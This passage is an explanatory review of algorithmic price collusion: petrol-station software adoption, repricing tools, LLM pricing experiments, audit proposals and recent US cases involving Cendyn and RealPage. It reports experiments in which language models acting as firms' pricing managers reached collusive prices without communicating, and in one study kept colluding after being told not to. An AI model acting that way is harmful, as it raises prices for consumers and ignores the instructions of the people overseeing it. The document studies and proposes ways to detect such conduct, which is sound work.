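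Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software when its margins were about to rise for some other reason. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrument, or stand-in, for each station's own decision. This share should affect the decision, because headquarters sometimes helps its stations pay for new technology, but it should not depend on the station's local conditions. On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15% overall, but there was no increase at stations with no local competitor.

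In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. They were then almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had adopted. (Slides by Calzolari (2026), *AI and Competition in Agentic Markets*, still give 28%, an older figure.)

The study's most persuasive finding is that the software had no effect at monopoly stations. If the software had only predicted demand better, or if headquarters had raised prices everywhere when it introduced the software, monopoly stations should have gained too. So the software probably weakened competition between neighbouring stations.

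It is much less clear how adoption had this effect. Where all the stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This looks like punishment, but a simple rule written by a person, such as "match any cut at once", would produce the same pattern, and the researchers never saw the software. They also don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier, whose program might have coordinated their prices. The researchers identified adopters partly by how quickly they reacted, which helps explain the fast reactions but not why adopters respond more to cuts than to rises.

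According to Frick, margins took a couple of years to rise, which fits gradual learning. But two years of hourly prices is only about 17,500 periods, far fewer than Q-learning or Frick's faster programs needed. If the stations' programs did learn to collude, they learned by a quicker method or were trained beforehand. The study shows that prices can rise when neighbouring stations all adopt pricing software, which the simulations could not establish, but it can't show that learned retaliation was the reason.

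In other markets, adoption has had the opposite effect at first. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of online sellers, found that firms cut their prices by 16.93% when they started using repricing tools, and that market prices fell by 9.67%. Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to try to get competitors to follow. The study found these strategies effective. Their designers intended prices to rise, whereas the algorithms in the 2020 experiment learned to collude without being designed to.

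### What commercial tools do

Automated pricing is common online. By 2015, more than a third of the sellers of about 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices, according to a finding cited in the working-paper version of the 2020 article by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. It is harder to establish how much of this pricing software learns.

Calzolari and Hanspach collected the advertised features of 185 repricing tools from 130 companies. The companies advertised 101 of the tools (55%) as using artificial intelligence, but only 50 (27%) as self-learning, and they mentioned game theory for just 10. Many of the other tools followed rules set by the seller, such as pricing five euros above the cheapest competitor as long as the margin remained above a minimum.

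These are marketing claims, and the researchers could not inspect the programs. Some companies may call a tool self-learning when it only updates a demand forecast. Even a tool that does learn may be designed to set prices without weighing future profits, or to maximize sales volume instead of profit, and would then lack an incentive to collude that the 2020 programs had. On the other hand, the survey leaves out software that large companies build for themselves. Calzolari lists Uber, Zalando and Alibaba among the firms that use machine learning to set prices. The 27% is also a share of products on offer, not of the sales or sellers that self-learning tools account for.

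### Language models as pricing managers

Large language models don't have the speed problem, because they can follow an instruction to maximise profit from the first period. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested them in a four-firm version of the 2020 market. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers (Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek), with reasoning set to its minimum. Each model managed one firm and received a table of the last 20 periods and short notes it had written for itself. Lee instructed the models to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning coordination or undercutting. The models could not communicate.

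Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times for 200 periods. When all four firms used Claude, the average profit gain was 79%. It was 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. Four Q-learning programs had reached 56% in the 2020 paper. GPT firms showed no gain because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and too many customers stopped buying. If firms changed prices every hour, 200 periods would take just over eight days.

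Mixing models didn't reliably restore competition. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than markets where each of the same models competed only against copies of itself, because Gemini opened with the highest price and stayed high. Its rivals priced a few cents lower and took more of the profit. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five.

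That makes it doubtful whether this is collusion as Denicolò and his co-authors define it, since a firm that rarely retaliates gives its rivals little reason to keep their prices high. A single firm that cut its price from the monopoly level of 2.05 to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 if the others left their prices unchanged. Some economists prefer a broader definition. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) quotes one by Abada and colleagues that covers any supracompetitive outcome produced by learning algorithms "without human design to produce those outcomes". This definition is simpler to apply, but it covers both genuine and spurious collusion.

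The results also depend on details that a firm might not think about. Lee describes an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 models reached high prices in a two-firm market, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. In another, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did. Unlike the Q-learning programs, language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about pricing, which may explain their high prices more than anything they learn from their rivals.

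### Software on the buyers' side

Customers in all these simulations respond to prices by a fixed formula, which may become unrealistic as people let software shop for them. Calzolari reports an experiment in which a Q-learning buyer faced two Q-learning sellers like those in the 2020 simulations. The buyer could misstate its demand, and it learned to buy disproportionately more from whichever seller was cheaper. This made undercutting more profitable, so the sellers could sustain collusion only at lower prices. Total welfare rose by 10.8%, and most of the gain went to the buyer. The sellers sold more, so their profits didn't fall.

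Software that only advises buyers can still raise the prices they pay. Calzolari also summarises a 2025 simulation by the same four economists in which buyers relied on a recommendation system to find products. The system made buyers more willing to pay for what it suggested and less sensitive to price, and sellers responded by raising prices by 7–15%. The higher prices cost buyers more than they gained from better matches and easier searches, but each buyer was still better off using the system than searching alone.

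## What the authors want competition law to do

If two firms' programs learned to collude on their own, neither firm would have broken the law in most countries. The four Bologna economists and Joseph Harrington explain why in *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, an article in *Science* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). When people collude, they first communicate, then adopt a pricing rule that includes retaliation against anyone who undercuts, and finally charge higher prices. In 1995, for example, the heads of the auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's planned their collusion in a limousine at Kennedy Airport.

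Courts focus on communication between firms because the other elements of collusion are hard to prove. The competitive price depends on costs and demand that outsiders can't measure precisely, and the pricing rule exists only in employees' heads. If the threat of a price war works, the war never happens, so there is nothing to observe. American courts therefore want evidence that one firm invited a competitor to collude and that the competitor accepted. Programs that teach themselves to collude leave no evidence of an invitation, and a court would have to decide that software has a mind before it could find a "meeting of minds".

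But investigators can examine a program's pricing rule far more easily than a manager's. The Science article bases its proposal on this difference.

| | Communication | Pricing rule | High prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Takes place and can be proved | In employees' heads, out of reach | Visible but hard to judge |
| Self-taught programs | None | In the software, open to testing | Visible but hard to judge |

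### Which programs escape the law

*Algorithmic Pricing* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2019), a survey Denicolò co-wrote for the Review of Industrial Organization, separated programs that learn by experiment from older "adaptive" ones. An adaptive program estimates demand and calculates a price, or follows a fixed rule, such as charging a set fraction of the rival's price. It can't collude unless its programmer specifies which high price to aim for and how to punish a rival that cuts its price. Programmers at competing firms would have to coordinate on both, just as managers would. They would probably have to communicate, and their code would be evidence against them.

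Adaptive programs can also produce absurdly high prices without colluding. In one example from the survey, the price of a second-hand book about flies reached $24 million on Amazon, apparently because two sellers' programs each set their price as a multiple of the other's. If one seller charges 0.99 times its rival's price and the other charges 1.3 times, the price rises by about 29% each time both reprice, and neither seller is likely to find a buyer.

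Calvano and colleagues distinguished the cases more finely in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle in July 2020. Managers may agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. Competitors may hand their pricing to the same software company, which coordinates them in what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke cartel. Or a programmer may write in a collusive strategy, or set the program to count rivals' profits as well as its own firm's. The authors saw nothing conceptually new in any of these, because people still decide to collude. Programs that learn to collude on their own are different, because their owners may not know about it. The authors doubted that anyone could treat such inadvertent collusion as a crime.

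The authors are a little too comfortable about programmed collusion. They rightly call it traditional ground, but tacit collusion between people is traditionally legal, and two programmers could each write "match any price cut at once" without ever speaking to each other.

### The argument about errors

The 2019 survey, like the 2018 discussion paper, traces the law's leniency to two assumptions: that tacit collusion is rare and that investigators can't reliably detect it. According to the July 2020 article, pricing programs might undermine both. They may collude more often than people do, so a lenient law would miss more collusion. Authorities could demand copies of the programs and test them in a simulation of the industry, which is impossible with managers. A stricter law would therefore punish fewer innocent firms than it would when people set prices. The article adds that remedies would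 be easier, because an authority could order firms to stop using a program that tends to collude, whereas people can't forget how to collude once they have learned.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that prices look suspicious in 1,000 markets but firms are tacitly colluding in only 10. A strict law that catches 80% of the guilty and wrongly condemns 10% of the innocent would produce 8 correct findings and 99 wrongful ones. If pricing programs raised the number of collusive markets to 200, and testing cut the rate of wrongful findings to 2%, the law would produce 160 correct findings and 16 wrongful ones. But if testing improved and collusion stayed rare, it would still produce 8 correct findings and about 20 wrongful ones. The case for a stricter law therefore depends on collusion being fairly common as well as testable.

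There is little evidence that algorithmic collusion is common. The July 2020 article based its claim that programs may collude more readily than people on an analogy with chess and Go, where learning programs far outperform humans, and said there was no clear evidence yet. It concluded that whether policy should change was hard to tell, but four months later the Science article called for a change.

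### Testing a program for collusion

The 2019 survey argued that an outright ban on pricing algorithms would probably sacrifice too much efficiency. It also raised concerns about requiring a regulator to approve each program before use, as regulators do with new drugs. A regulator might approve program A because it doesn't collude with B, C or D, and someone might then develop a better program, E, which colludes with A but with none of the others. Banning E would keep a superior product off the market, and banning A would penalise firms that had invested in an approved program.

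The survey therefore suggested seriously considering intervention after the fact, under a new legal standard. The Science article describes a possible standard, under which authorities would examine whether firms' programs had adopted a collusive pricing rule, rather than whether the firms had communicated. One legal route would be to prohibit certain pricing algorithms, perhaps under Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. The article cites a 2017 case, *U.S. v. Michael Coscia*, as a precedent because it made certain programmed trading rules illegal. The other route would be to hold firms responsible for whatever pricing rules their programs learn, which would give them a reason to monitor the software themselves.

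To find out what a program has learned, investigators would put it through the impulse-response test from the 2020 experiment, using many different price changes. The authors list several signs to look for:

- a temporary price war after a cut
- prices that move in step, with one firm changing its price and the other matching it
- a stronger reaction to a rival's price cut than to a price rise

Computer scientists might also give a pricing program a second module that explains the program's strategy in words, since programs may collude in ways no economist has thought of.

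All this would first need research, which the article sets out in three steps. Researchers would create collusion in the laboratory, using realistic market models where they know the competitive price and so can recognise a collusive one. They would then examine the trained programs to find which features of their pricing rules are associated with high prices. Finally, they would try to constrain the learning process so that those features don't develop, much as computer scientists already try to stop algorithms from discriminating by race or gender.

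Assad, Calvano and colleagues are more cautious in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), an Oxford Review of Economic Policy article that brought together the Bologna team, the researchers behind the German petrol study and a third group that studies online marketplaces. They thought it too early to recommend specific policies and advised regulators "to move cautiously, but to continue moving". They suggested a census of petrol-pricing software to see whether competing stations use the same product. They also raised the possibility of giving regulators access to algorithms and training data, but warned that firms customise their programs, that small design choices can change the results, and that a program's behaviour may depend on its competitors.

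The third group proposes a remedy that doesn't require proof of collusion. A marketplace such as Amazon controls which products shoppers see, so it can reward sellers that cut their prices. The simplest policy is to show only the cheapest few products. Sellers that are already colluding may lower their common price only slightly, which leaves shoppers with less choice and little saving. A second version also gives a seller that cuts its price an advantage in later periods, so that it stays visible even if rivals undercut it somewhat. This makes it harder for rivals to punish the price cut. In simulations with patient Q-learning sellers, the simple policy had mixed results, while the second lowered prices substantially and benefited shoppers across a wide range of settings.

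But the marketplace has to want lower prices. Sellers' total revenue fell in these simulations, and many marketplaces take a percentage of it. The researchers think lower prices might attract enough new shoppers to make up for the loss.

### Is there a problem to solve?

The July 2020 article names the economist Ulrich Schwalbe and the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel as sceptics who point to how few cases there have been and think existing law can deal with them. According to the 2021 article, Schwalbe also considered tacit collusion by algorithms unlikely in changing, real-world markets. Denicolò and his co-authors replied with the petrol study and the experiment, in which programs kept prices high even when demand varied and firms were unequal.

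This answers the claim that programs can't collude without communicating, but not the claim that they rarely do so in practice. The long training times and the collapse of high prices when programs face new partners both support the sceptics. The shortage of cases is weaker evidence than it appears, because authorities have little reason to investigate conduct that isn't illegal, and the 2019 survey noted that pessimists suspected authorities were poorly equipped to recognise it.

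The French and German competition authorities discussed the experiment in their 2019 joint study, *Algorithms and Competition*, and the OECD discussed it in a 2023 background note, *Algorithmic Competition*.

### The difficulty of defining a forbidden rule

Competitive firms also cut their prices when a rival does, so a ban on retaliation could discourage competition. The Science article argues that a collusive price war is different because it is temporary and happens only when a price cut sets it off.

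The 2020 market shows why the recovery in prices matters. After the forced cut to 1.58, the rival charged about 1.55. By the demand formula, a firm that cared only about this period's profit would have gone even lower, to about 1.52. The size of the response therefore doesn't distinguish punishment from ordinary competition. The programs' return to 1.78 looks more unusual, because two firms that each kept choosing the most profitable reply to the other's last price would have drifted down to the Bertrand-Nash price of 1.47 and stayed there.

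Yet recovery isn't proof either, since even the random tables in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's tests usually recovered. And because trained programs also cut their prices after a rival raises its own, a test for stronger reactions to cuts than to rises might well clear them. Investigators would need to calculate whether undercutting was profitable, which would require a good model of the industry's demand and costs. Courts avoid judging prices directly because they lack some of this same information.

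To see the prices customers faced, investigators would also have to test a firm's program against its competitors' programs, saved in the state they were in when prices were high. High prices collapse when trained programs are paired with new ones, so an investigator who tested one firm's program against a stand-in could easily conclude that it was harmless.

### High prices without retaliation

A rule against collusive pricing would not cover spurious collusion, which comes from poor learning. According to the 2021 article, this is no cause for worry, because competitors would soon undercut such prices. That may be too optimistic. The language models in Lee's experiment kept prices high although one of them rarely retaliated, and a firm earning more than competitive profits may be slow to replace its software. The Science article says that high prices harm consumers however firms arrive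 at them. If so, it is odd for liability to depend on whether the programs would have punished a price cut.

The computer scientists Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed an audit in 2024 that avoids the question. The auditor uses a seller's records to measure its regret, meaning the extra profit it could have earned by pricing differently, and passes the seller if its regret is low. To measure regret, the auditor groups the periods by the price the seller charged. For each group, the auditor works out which single replacement price would have earned the most, given what rivals charged in those periods.

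If both firms in the 2020 market charge 1.78, either could have earned 0.032 more per period by undercutting the other, so each firm's regret is 10% of its profit. Regret is zero at the Bertrand-Nash price. Genuine and spurious collusion would both fail the audit, which would not require anyone to interpret a price war or obtain a rival's program.

The audit has drawbacks of its own. The seller must have tried enough different prices to show how customers respond, and a firm would fail if its software set prices either too low or too high. The audit would also be much stricter than the law that applies to people. A manager may legally decide not to undercut a competitor because the competitor would respond, but a program that did the same would fail because the audit holds the competitor's prices fixed.

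### What courts and legislatures have done

The main American cases and laws concern competitors that share software or data. Such sharing is closer to a hub-and-spoke cartel than to the 2020 experiment, in which each firm had its own program and saw only public prices.

On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a lawsuit that accuses Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room rates through shared software from the company Cendyn. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) that this was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim go forward. The plaintiffs say the hotels fed private data on prices and occupancy into the software, accepted its recommendations about 90% of the time, and could override them only in exceptional circumstances. The court held that these allegations, if true, could support a finding that the hotels had agreed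 to fix prices. It made no finding about how the software works, and said there was nothing inherently wrong with using pricing algorithms.

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar case against Las Vegas hotels that used Cendyn's software, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in April 2026. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* that hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law by agreeing among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations. But the plaintiffs had dropped that claim by the time of the appeal and were challenging only the hotels' separate licences for the software. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential conflict between the two rulings. Arnold & Porter's view that the courts were mostly responding to different allegations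 seems more convincing, because the Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if the software shared hotels' confidential information.

Neither ruling would help a customer of two firms whose separate programs had learned on their own to collude. The firms would always charge the prices their software set, but they would have exchanged no private data and made no agreement.

The largest dispute involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Renters accuse the company and dozens of landlords of using the software to raise rents together. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359.9 million in cash, according to Robins Kaplan, one of the law firms leading the renters' case. The defendants that settled deny wrongdoing, so the settlements don't establish that the software was illegal. The case continues against other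 defendants. Angeion Group, which runs the official settlement website, does not list RealPage among the companies that settled. Law360 reported that in July the same court allowed the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia to seek fines and injunctions against RealPage and landlords, but not damages for residents whom the private settlements cover.

The federal government brought its own case, accusing RealPage and six landlords of breaking the main US antitrust law. In November 2025 the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage that would stop the company's software from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. This remedy would have made no difference in the Bologna simulation, because the programs there used no private data.

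California and New York passed laws in October 2025 that Fortune (2025) described as a crackdown on rent-setting software. New York's law applies to rental housing. RealPage asked a court to block it, and the request was still pending in January 2026, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap.

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting its recommendations. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. If two shops bought the same self-learning program, it might meet the definition even if it read only public prices. But the shops would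 not be liable without a conspiracy or coercion, and the provisions on common algorithms would not apply if each shop had developed its own program.
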